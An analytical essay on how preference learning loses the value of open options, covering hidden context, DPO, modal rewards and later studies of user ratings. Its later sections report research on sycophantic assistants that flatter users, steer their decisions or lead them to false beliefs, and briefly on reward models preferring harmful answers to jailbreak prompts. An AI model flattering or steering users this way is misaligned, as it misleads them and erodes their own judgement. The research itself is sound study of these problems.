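Suppose a system learns a reward from the diner's choices between fish and meat, with no record of the diner's mood. The diner picks each on half of the evenings. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference, only equal scores fit an even split. The learned reward therefore gives fish and meat the same score, and a system that maximises it gains nothing by keeping both available. If it offers only fish, the diner's meals are worth 7 on average, instead of the 10 that an open menu would give.

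For the same reason, the system would never give up anything to add the second dish. If each dish scores *c*, the best score is *c* on both menus, {fish} and {fish, meat}. Adding the second dish therefore leaves the learned score unchanged, even though it raises the value of the diner's meal by 3.

More data wouldn't help, because a thousand more evenings would give the same even split. Ratings wouldn't help either. If the diner honestly rated every meal out of 10 and the system learned the average for each dish, it would arrive at the correct figure of 7 for both, and it would still value the two-dish menu at 7. What it misses is Fisher's option value, the gap between the two sides of this inequality:

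E[max u(x, s)] ≥ max E[u(x, s)]

Choosing the best dish for each mood gives, on average, at least as much value as always choosing the dish with the highest average value. The two are equal only if one dish is best, or tied for best, in every mood. A reward that stores only one average per dish treats the difference as zero.

The loss is harder to notice when the diner usually wants the same dish. A diner who wants fish on 90 percent of evenings picks it in nine comparisons out of ten, and the formula fits those choices by giving fish a reward about 2.2 higher than the other dish. A system that always serves fish then delivers 9.4 on average instead of 10. The data would look to a developer like a clear preference with a little noise, although the diner loses 6 on one evening in ten.

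### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the diner's mood, an annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed and the day of the week. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it.

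One example is a diner who prefers fish three days in four but cares three times as much about getting the right dish on meat days. On fish days the diner values fish at 6⅔ and meat at 2⅔, and on meat days fish at 8 and meat at 20. Each dish is worth 7 on average (for meat, ¾ × 2⅔ + ¼ × 20), but the learned reward ranks fish first because the diner chooses it in three comparisons out of four. If meat were worth 24 on meat days, its average would rise to ¾ × 2⅔ + ¼ × 24 = 8, against 7 for fish, but the comparisons would not change.

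Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from users' comparisons to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may lose a way to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, no method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value.

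*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a wide class of models of how people choose. The paper mainly covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. In one example, three equally large groups of readers want summaries of different lengths.

| Readers | Short | Medium | Long |
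| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1⅓ | 1 | 1⅓ |

DPO ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average. Learning the true averages would correct that choice, but would raise the readers' average only from 1 to 1⅓. If each reader could pick a length, the average would be (4 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 3. Most of the loss therefore comes from giving everyone the same length.

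Shirali and colleagues show that even a little information about who gave each answer helps. For example, two comparisons from the same person can be used to estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO. They also tested richer information by fine-tuning a language model on labels from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average in 89.6 percent of test cases, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on labels that all three types agreed on. Both were judged against the average reward, so even a model that matched it perfectly would leave out what users gain from choosing.

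As a different remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged which chatbot answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The ranges were wider where the two aims conflicted. They also tested jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. With answers ranked by the low end of the range instead, the best version of their method made this mistake for 13 percent, and it was only two points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness.

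A range of scores would show that each dish is worth 10 on half of all evenings and 4 on the others, but not whether the two dishes are good on the same evenings, which the diner also needs to know.

| When the dishes are worth 10 | Value of one dish | Value of a menu with both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On opposite evenings | 7 | 10 |
| Independently of each other | 7 | 8.5 |
| On the same evenings | 7 | 7 |

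A diner who has to pick one dish, and tosses a coin when two are equally good, would pick each dish half the time in all three cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method treats the two scores in a comparison as independent. A system that assessed menus on the same assumption would value the second dish at 1.5 even if it had learned both ranges perfectly, but the correct value for our diner is 3.

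### What comparisons can identify

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) argues that comparison data encode only the probability that people prefer one output to another in a given recorded context. A Bradley-Terry fit recovers these probabilities if some set of scores can produce them, and otherwise gives the closest approximation. The diner's two clear preferences, one for each mood, appear in the data as a tie unless someone records the mood with each comparison.

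A tie can have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split among anonymous people who must pick one of two answers. Everyone may be answering at random. Half may always prefer one answer and half the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and the form made them pick. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced, anonymous comparisons can't separate these cases but that two changes to the feedback can. Letting people decline to choose reveals how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement between people:

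lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person's two answers disagree)

If half the people always want fish and the other half always want meat, two strangers disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so the measure is 1. If everyone answers at random, people disagree with strangers and with themselves half the time, so the measure is 0.

The measure is also 0 for a population of diners with changing moods if the second question comes on another evening, because each diner's two answers disagree as often as two strangers' answers do. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule that would treat such disagreement as noise to average away, which is how the diner lost 3. But if both questions come on the same evening, each diner gives the same answer twice and the measure is 1. To detect moods, a developer would therefore need to repeat questions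 both within an evening and across evenings. Such data may be scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any one user.

Feedback on how strongly people prefer an answer could also help. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on this strength as well as on which answer people prefer. Such feedback could distinguish a diner who has a strong preference every evening, but for different dishes depending on mood, from one who is indifferent, even though their pooled choices look alike.

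Rankings of three or more answers also carry information that pairwise comparisons miss, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that such rankings are necessary for identifying hidden types of annotator. Suppose one diner ranks fish first, pasta second and meat last on half of all evenings, and reverses the order on the others. A second diner is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. Both diners split evenly on every pair of dishes, so pairwise comparisons can't tell them apart. Full rankings can, because only the second diner ever ranks pasta first. A restaurant could therefore drop pasta without any loss to the first diner, but the second would sometimes lose their first choice.

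*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's comparisons, instead of averaging over people. A system could treat the diner as a new person every evening, ask a few questions at the table and then serve the right dish. This would yield the full 10 only if the kitchen still had both dishes, so the system would have to assign value to keeping both before it knew the diner's answers.

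### Preferences about what could happen

People may also have modal preferences, which are preferences about what could be done or reached, and not only about what happens. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", an instruction that a system can follow without ever going back.

An ordinary reward, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. Two robots might pass through the same states and take the same actions in two buildings, one where the way back stays open and one where it closes behind the robot. If the description of the state doesn't include this difference, an ordinary reward gives both robots the same score. Skalse and Abate therefore define a modal reward, R◇(s, a, T), which also depends on T, the rules that determine where each action leads.

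According to the first part of their Theorem 3, for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies (rules for behaving) in the same order. The proof is short. Because the rules of a given environment are fixed, one can calculate the modal reward for each state and action and use those numbers as the ordinary reward. For the instruction about returning, this means listing and penalising every state from which the start is out of reach.

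The other part is that no single ordinary reward gives the right order in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that some ordinary reward matches it everywhere. This follows directly from the definition. How much it matters depends on how often a system will act in environments unlike the ones where it learned. Skalse and Abate argue that it matters a great deal, because listing the bad states takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and developers use reinforcement learning largely to avoid needing such knowledge.

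They also require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy. If a reward only had to rank one chosen policy highest, an ordinary reward could do so for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

The theorem applies to some of the things people call freedom of choice more than others. A preference for reversibility is modal because whether someone can reverse a decision depends on what the environment allows next. A preference for having more options is usually modal too, though an ordinary reward can score the number of options if they appear in the state, as dishes do on a printed menu. Choice autonomy concerns an event, such as whether the diner or the waiter orders, so an ordinary reward can score it as long as the record includes who decided.

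### A door and a drop

Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch things but dislikes it losing the ability to go back. They value each step at −1 and losing the way back at −5. In the building where the robot trains, a four-step route passes through a door that locks behind it, and a six-step route avoids the door. The short route is worth −4 − 5 = −9 to the person, and the long one is worth −6. If the person's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the long route about 95 percent of the time. A reward model that already has the right value for a step can fit these comparisons by penalising the door by 5.

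The robot then moves to a new building. A four-step route passes through a similar door that doesn't lock, and a five-step route goes over a drop that the robot can't climb back up.

| Building | Route | Cost to the person | Cost under the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 4 steps, door that locks | 9 | 9 |
| Training | 6 steps, no door | 6 | 6 |
| New | 4 steps, door that doesn't lock | 4 | 9 |
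| New | 5 steps, drop | 10 | 5 |

The learned reward is exactly right in the first building, but in the second it leads the robot to choose the drop. The robot avoids a harmless door and can no longer go back, and the person loses 10 instead of 4.

More comparisons from the training building wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the person's true preference and the learned reward agree about every route there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the case of unlimited feedback, in which a complete set of comparisons from one environment fixes the order of all the paths possible there. Those comparisons can't include paths that occur only in other environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that many rewards can explain the same preferences, and lists extra environments among the ways to narrow down the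 rewards.

Training in several buildings helps only if the model has information about which doors lock. Suppose half of them do, and the person can tell which but the model can't. The person prefers the six-step route 95 percent of the time when the door locks and 12 percent of the time when it doesn't. Pooled, these answers favour the long route by 54 to 46. The model fits them with a penalty of about 2.1 for every door, which is too small for the doors that lock and too large for the others.

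### Scoring a clip by where it leads

A learned reward can also go wrong in the robot's original building, because of how the model interprets comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that people also care about the situation at the end of the clip. In one of their clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

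Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by its regret in the technical sense, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour could still earn from that point on. Their model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to regret, so that people tend to prefer the clip with less of it. When chance plays a part, the model compares each action's expected result with that of the best action available.

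Counting the value of the end state recovers much of what an open option is worth. Suppose the diner walks to a restaurant that serves only fish in one clip, and to one that serves fish and meat in another. Nobody has eaten yet, so both clips contain zero reward, and a model that adds up rewards predicts an even split. The regret model also counts the value of the best continuation, which is 7 at the first restaurant and 10 at the second if the reward depends on the diner's mood and the diner learns their mood before ordering. Walking to the fish restaurant therefore has a regret of 3 and walking to the other has none, so the model predicts that people will prefer the second clip about 95 percent of the time.

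But on a day when the diner is certain to want fish, the best continuation is worth 10 at both restaurants. The model then predicts an even split, including for a diner who values having meat on the menu at 1. V counts only the best continuation, so an option the diner won't use adds nothing to it. If this diner keeps choosing clips that lead to the longer menu, the model can fit those choices only by attaching a reward to the restaurant itself or by treating the diner as sometimes wanting meat. Kreps's theorem always allows the second explanation, but here it would be false.

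Knox and colleagues tested both models with Mechanical Turk workers, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a small sum that depended on the road. After learning the rules and driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

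The regret model predicted these preferences better than the model that adds up rewards. Its average prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62, on a scale where guessing scores 0.69. It typically gave a probability of about 57 percent to the answer people chose, compared with 54 percent for the other model. When the difference in reward between two clips was held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. With little data, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often, although both models did well with plenty of data.

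The improvement is modest and comes from a single simple task. Participants had learned that the aim was to make money for the delivery company, so they had no reason to value a route that the van would never take. The experiment supports taking into account where a clip leads, but it can't show whether people value options for their own sake.

Comparisons of chatbot answers usually treat each answer as a one-step clip. Knox and colleagues point out that when clips are this short, adding up rewards gives the same predictions no matter how much weight future rewards get. If an answer leaves a user with fewer good ways to continue, the learned reward reflects this only if the person comparing the answers took it into account.

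### Rewards with more inputs

One reply is that developers can make the mood an input to the reward. Fish then scores 10 and meat 4 in a fish mood, and the reverse in a meat mood. A system that plans with this reward and expects to learn the mood before ordering values the two-dish menu at 10. The averaging problem comes from the missing input, not from using a single number as the reward.

A reward can also depend on the whole history instead of only the latest state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review what such changes allow. In 2021 Abel and other colleagues proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based on the latest state scores every policy in the set above every policy outside it. Skalse and Abate give the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both best under such a reward,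 then any mixture of the two is equally good. Michael Bowling and colleagues later showed that a reward can represent preferences over policies that use the whole history if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a further condition about time. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a system can sometimes act optimally on people's preferences even when no reward function captures them.

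A reward that depends on history can express the bonus *b* in simple cases. Sen's notation x/S, for choosing x from the set S, includes the menu as part of the outcome. If the record also includes the menu, a reward can give 10 to fish from {fish} and 11 to fish from {fish, meat}. Learning that difference would require people to compare meals from different menus. *ResponseRank* notes in its discussion of earlier results that learned scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect. If each comparison is between dishes from the same menu, the data don't show what a longer menu is worth.

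Modal facts, or facts about what is possible, are harder to include, because a history may show that a door closed without showing whether it would open again. Skalse and Abate sketch a reward that depends partly on how well the system could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start. In the robot example, a penalty of 5 for losing the way back would give the right answer in both buildings. They leave building and testing such a reward to others, though some existing algorithms for avoiding side effects already preserve options in a similar way.

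Another reply is that people often want options for instrumental reasons, which an ordinary reward can handle if the system takes uncertainty into account. The person with the robot may dislike losing the way back because there is a one-in-ten chance that the robot will have to return, and being stuck would then mean a loss of 50. The expected loss is 5, the same as before. A reward that subtracts 50 if the robot has to return and is stuck depends only on what happens. A system that plans with this reward, the right odds and an accurate map would choose correctly in both buildings.

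The same applies to uncertainty about the reward itself. A system that thinks the diner is equally likely to be in a fish mood or a meat mood, and expects to learn which before ordering, would value the second dish at 3. But it must also allow for tastes that change. If it assumes that the diner has one fixed taste, it will conclude from a single fish dinner that the diner always prefers fish. It will then drop meat from the menu, and later meals will again be worth 7 on average.

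Uncertainty about what they will want can't explain all of a menu's value to someone who likes having options. Given that a diner wants fish tonight, the system assigns zero value to having meat on the menu as well. That is correct for a diner who cares only about the meal, but too low by 1 for a diner who would pay 1 to have meat available. If developers fit the system to the second diner's restaurant choices without including mood, it may account for the extra value by overestimating the chance that the diner will want meat. They could avoid this by recording the diner's mood as well as the menu, and by asking the diner to compare the same fish dinner with and without meat on the menu.

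## What users' ratings of AI assistants show

Chatbot users usually give feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and they seldom compare sets of options. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to study conversations in which people might hand over their judgement to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

The researchers looked for three risks: that Claude would lead a user to a false belief, that the user would let Claude judge right and wrong for them, and that the user would leave value-laden decisions or actions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. A Claude model graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For the third risk, moderate means that the user regularly leaves significant decisions to Claude, and severe means that they leave many, in several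 areas of life.

Severe risks were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

### Ratings of conversations that Claude steered

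Sharma and colleagues then graded 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8 percent were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk and across all topics.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users said they had sent a message that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but regret was one of the signs used to identify these conversations, so low ratings were almost inevitable. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly didn't regret it, and their ratings were above average. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in only about 1 in 5,600 of the December conversations,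 but people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

Timing could explain part of the higher ratings for risky conversations. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from about 78 percent before June 2025 to about 83 percent afterwards, and risky conversations also became more common, especially after May. If they were twice as common in the later period, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate almost 1 percentage point above the overall average.

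Many of the severe cases ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and users who dislike being told what to do would probably leave much sooner, so their ratings may be missing. The grading is also rough. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level error can confuse mild, which counts as low risk in this comparison, with moderate, which doesn't.

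### What the ratings can rule out

If most of the people who rated these conversations had noticed Claude taking over their decisions and disliked it at the time, their ratings should have been below average. The data make it unlikely that most did, but they fit several other explanations.

Users may sincerely want to defer to an assistant. Sharma and colleagues accept this possibility, and over a quarter of the participants in Freundt and colleagues' main experiment paid to have a stranger choose for them. Users may instead like being agreed with, which is nearly the opposite wish, because an assistant that agrees with everything leaves the user's decision in place, while one that gives orders replaces it. The three risks include both kinds of behaviour.

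Users may also value open options but not feel that they have lost any. A user whom Claude tells to send a message can still delete it. Such advice may affect *d*, the extra value of deciding for oneself, but it doesn't change the number of options. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave that number out of their definition, so even a prisoner with little freedom can count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. They leave the question of whether AI narrows people's range of actions to later research.

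The ratings also don't compare one reply with another. Someone who clicks thumbs-up after Claude decides for them might have liked a list of alternatives even better. Users click under a single reply, but their rating depends on the conversation that led up to it, so the thumbs-up may be for an earlier joke or a well-written email.

### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues got closer to a comparison by testing a preference model, which scores replies during training. One Claude model wrote 3,600 conversations that might tempt an assistant to take over. Another answered each one ten times under instructions to be as validating and decisive as possible, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw such replies. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each of these 32 times without those instructions. A Claude model then judged whether each reply supported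 the user in a false belief or in handing over a judgement or decision.

The researchers let the preference model pick the best of a growing number of replies. Suppose that half the replies to every prompt are of the kind they were looking for. If the preference model always favours that kind, it will pick one from a set of four unless all four are of the other kind, which gives

1 − (½)⁴ ≈ 94%

If a preference model always scores these replies lower, their share of the chosen replies falls to (½)⁴, or about 6 percent. If it scores both kinds equally, the share stays at 50 percent. Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, changed the share little even when choosing from all 32 replies.

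The model may still have had preferences on individual prompts. If it always favoured such replies on half of the prompts and always avoided them on the rest, the average would also be 50 percent. Errors by the grader would hide a preference too, and Sharma and colleagues found replies that the grader had classified differently for no apparent reason.

In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a hungry, tired user with a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In one reply, the assistant tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. In the other, it also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that people would prefer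 the first about 73 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues chose the example to illustrate this preference, so it can't show how common the preference is.

Both replies leave the user with the same options and recommend much the same thing, but the second doesn't do what the user asked. Someone who usually likes to make their own decisions could prefer the first reply on a bad day, so the example is weak evidence about how much people value choosing. The grader's categories are also broad, since a reply could count as resisting the risk if it offered several perspectives, corrected a fact or refused to help.

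### Agreement and approval

Controlled experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to different assistants. Several have tested sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version treated the user's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. Immediately afterwards, people given the sycophantic version rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again, but were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship with the other person. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, found the same gaps in rated quality and willingness to return.

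Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results don't show how people would rate an assistant that laid out several ways to respond. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a milder contrast, comparing four versions of one language model. One was instructed to be objective, one somewhat sycophantic and one very sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a test that repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the most sycophantic version 9 percent.

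Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and average trust was 3.73 and 4.26. People also found the objective version less respectful. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

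People became less confident in their opinion in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the ordinary one, although this result is less certain than the ratings. An assistant that keeps another view open may therefore lose approval because it leaves people less sure, even if they would want to hear that view. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked only its tone when it disagreed.

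### How often assistants leave the decision to the user

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, which measures assistants' behaviour instead of users' approval. It has 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. For one of these, "Defer Important Decisions", a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, gives reasons why it should, and says they will act on the answer. The assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the user.

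The 25 models tested, all available by 2025, averaged 39 percent on this behaviour. Anthropic's models averaged 60 percent, Google's 43, Meta's 30, OpenAI's 26 and xAI's 18. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still ended with a recommendation. The average was only 24 percent on another of the six behaviours, asking for missing information before answering.

These scores don't measure what users want. A language model assigned them, and the 468 people who also assessed some of the replies were checking for faults on a list, not saying which assistant they would like to use. These people agreed with one another less than the language model agreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer low-scoring assistants, and they advise developers not to train for a high score. In the decision test, an assistant can do well only by declining the user's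 explicit request.

Assistants may also leave options out because the user wants a short answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested several assistants on 20 scenarios in which a user faces a choice, and counted replies that named an option without explaining the trade-off. When users asked the assistant to keep it simple, between 15 and 55 percent of replies did this, depending on the model. When the assistant had a stored preference for short answers, between 3 and 38 percent did. A user who gives such a reply a thumbs-up may be glad to have saved time and not know that the assistant left anything out.

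### Measures taken later

Users give most of these ratings right after a conversation, before they can know how a decision turned out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK beyond the conversation. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers measured well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, and 60 percent of people followed the advice even on serious, high-stakes matters. The advice didn't improve their well-being. This is a reason to doubt that people's willingness to follow advice shows that it is good, but well-being is too broad a measure to show whether they would rather have decided for themselves.

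Longer exposure can have effects that a single rating misses. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant every other day for three weeks. Sycophancy worsened how they felt about contact with other people. Repeated use also changes the ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful and how close to them the chatbot seemed more than personalization did. Loyal users' high ratings may therefore partly reflect familiarity.

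A favourable rating also doesn't show how much an assistant influenced someone. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but also more sycophantic. Yet people made similar decisions about donating real money whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. An assistant can also change which option a person wants while leaving every option open. The assistants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) withheld recommendations and left the decision to users, but users' values still shifted in a common direction, and their favourable ratings of the assistants did not reveal the shift.

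### Letting users choose the kind of help

People can choose between kinds of assistant instead of rating replies. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with bonuses that depended on how much they gained. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, and could ignore the help on any turn. Afterwards they said which kind they would want if they played again. The last column of the table compares the group's gains with those of groups without AI, as a share of the largest gains possible. That share was 0.537 for groups without AI.

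| Kind of help | Would want it again | Used it for at least one offer | Change in the group's gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor: recommends a move, and the player decides | 44.0% | 72.0% | +0.006 |
| Coach: comments on the move the player has planned | 15.2% | 61.7% | +0.026 |
| Delegate: moves for the player, who can't veto it | 19.3% | 64.6% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21.4 percent wanted no AI help. More than twice as many people chose the Advisor as chose the Delegate, and one explained that they liked having "full control". But control can't be the only reason, because the Coach also left every decision to the player and was the least popular of the three. Many people seem to have wanted suggestions they were free to reject.

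Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people preferred and what worked best, because only the Delegate appeared to raise the group's gains. That increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The estimated gain per player was also small, at 0.028, and could be due to chance. Players may therefore have given up little or nothing by preferring the Advisor. They also didn't have to give up anything to name a favourite, so the 44 percent can't be used to work out how much they would give up to keep control.

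People choosing an adviser may also want to hear a case for something they hadn't planned to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser to consult about a dilemma. They picked one that shared their values but favoured a different decision 40 percent of the time, one that shared both their values and their decision 31 percent of the time, and one that shared only their decision 29 percent of the time. People in the sycophancy experiments gave higher ratings to assistants that agreed with them, but they gave those ratings just after the conversation. As with Gilbert and Ebert's photographs, what people choose beforehand may differ from what pleases them afterwards.

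Neither experiment offered a direct choice between an assistant that decides and one that presents several options. The Advisor recommended one move at a time, so its popularity suggests that people like to make the final decision, but not that they want more moves to choose from.

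## Ways to measure the value of open options and build it into an AI system's objective

Asking people what they would pay for an option both before and after they know what they want would separate some of the motives for keeping options open. Suppose the diner has a table at the fish restaurant and is equally likely to want fish or meat. The day before, a researcher asks what the diner would pay to have meat on the menu as well, and the diner says 4. The next day the diner wants fish. The researcher asks again before the diner orders, and the diner says 1.

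The first price includes the option value of 3 and the bonus *b*. By the second, the diner knows their mood, so only *b* should be left:

first price − second price = (3 + *b*) − *b* = 3

On a meat day the diner would have paid 7: 6 for the better meal and 1 for *b*. A consistent diner's first price is therefore the average of the two later ones, ½ × 1 + ½ × 7 = 4. A first price above that average would suggest the diner misjudges the odds or overweights option value, as Gorji and colleagues' participants did.

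### Narrowing down the bonus

The second price shows only that *b* is at most 1, because the diner may still be uncertain. If the diner thinks there is a 5 percent chance of wanting meat, that chance is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and *b* is 0.7. If the chance is one in six, it is worth 1, and *b* is 0.

It would help if the researcher offered to add a dominated option, such as yesterday's fish, to a menu that already has today's. If the diner pays 0.4 for it, doubt about their mood can't be the reason, and *b* probably lies between 0.4 and 1. If the diner refuses to pay, the result would be harder to interpret, since some people may enjoy having a choice only when it is among dishes they might order. A very bad dish could also put the diner off, as the very bad hospital did for some survey respondents.

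Another way is to take two options the person likes equally, as Freundt and colleagues did, and ask what having both is worth. Lotteries with stated odds suit this better than dishes, because when two dishes are almost equally good, a slight change of mood is enough to make the second one useful. Freundt and colleagues think their principle works for any options people have well-defined preferences about, but they warn that a taste for choosing may depend heavily on the context.

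The researcher could also keep asking. If the diner never orders meat on 100 fish days, the chance of wanting it on such a day is probably below 3 percent. If meat would then be worth 6 more than fish, a chance that small makes the option of ordering it worth less than 0.2. A diner who still pays 1 for the option has a *b* of at least 0.8, unless they are insuring against something rarer and more serious.

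Researchers could separate the value of having options, of choosing, and of being able to change a choice by asking the diner for further prices on a day when the diner is sure of wanting fish.

| What the diner can buy | What stays the same | What the price measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meat on the menu, with a waiter who always brings fish | The meal and who orders it | Having more options |
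| The right to order instead of the waiter | The meal and the menu | Being the one who chooses |
| The right to change an order until the food comes | The menu and who orders | Being able to change a choice |

The experiment that Coutts and Toussaert registered comes close to this design, but its participants edit their menus only in the first session, so it measures only the earlier price. Because the fee is fixed, the experiment also shows who wants an option but not how much they want it. Each edited menu has only a 5 percent chance of determining the work, which gives people little reason to edit it carefully. Letting participants edit their menus again a week later, after they have decided how many screens to do, would measure the later price.

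### What comparisons of finished outputs leave out

People who train AI systems by comparing two clips or two written answers are never shown a menu, but they could be. A developer might ask the diner to choose between the fish restaurant and the one with both dishes, first the day before and then on a fish day. If the diner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer menu's lead of 4 the day before means that they pick it 98 percent of the time, and its lead of 1 on the fish day means that they pick it 73 percent of the time. The developer couldn't learn either number from comparisons of finished dinners.

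Freundt and colleagues consider it infeasible to use observational data or survey measures to identify the intrinsic value of choosing, because almost any real choice also brings practical benefits that differ from person to person.

### Empowerment

Some researchers avoid the need for such feedback by writing the value of options into the system's objective. Their usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions, A, and the state they end up in, S:

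empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the person could pick their actions. The bracketed term is how much knowing the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about where the person will end up.

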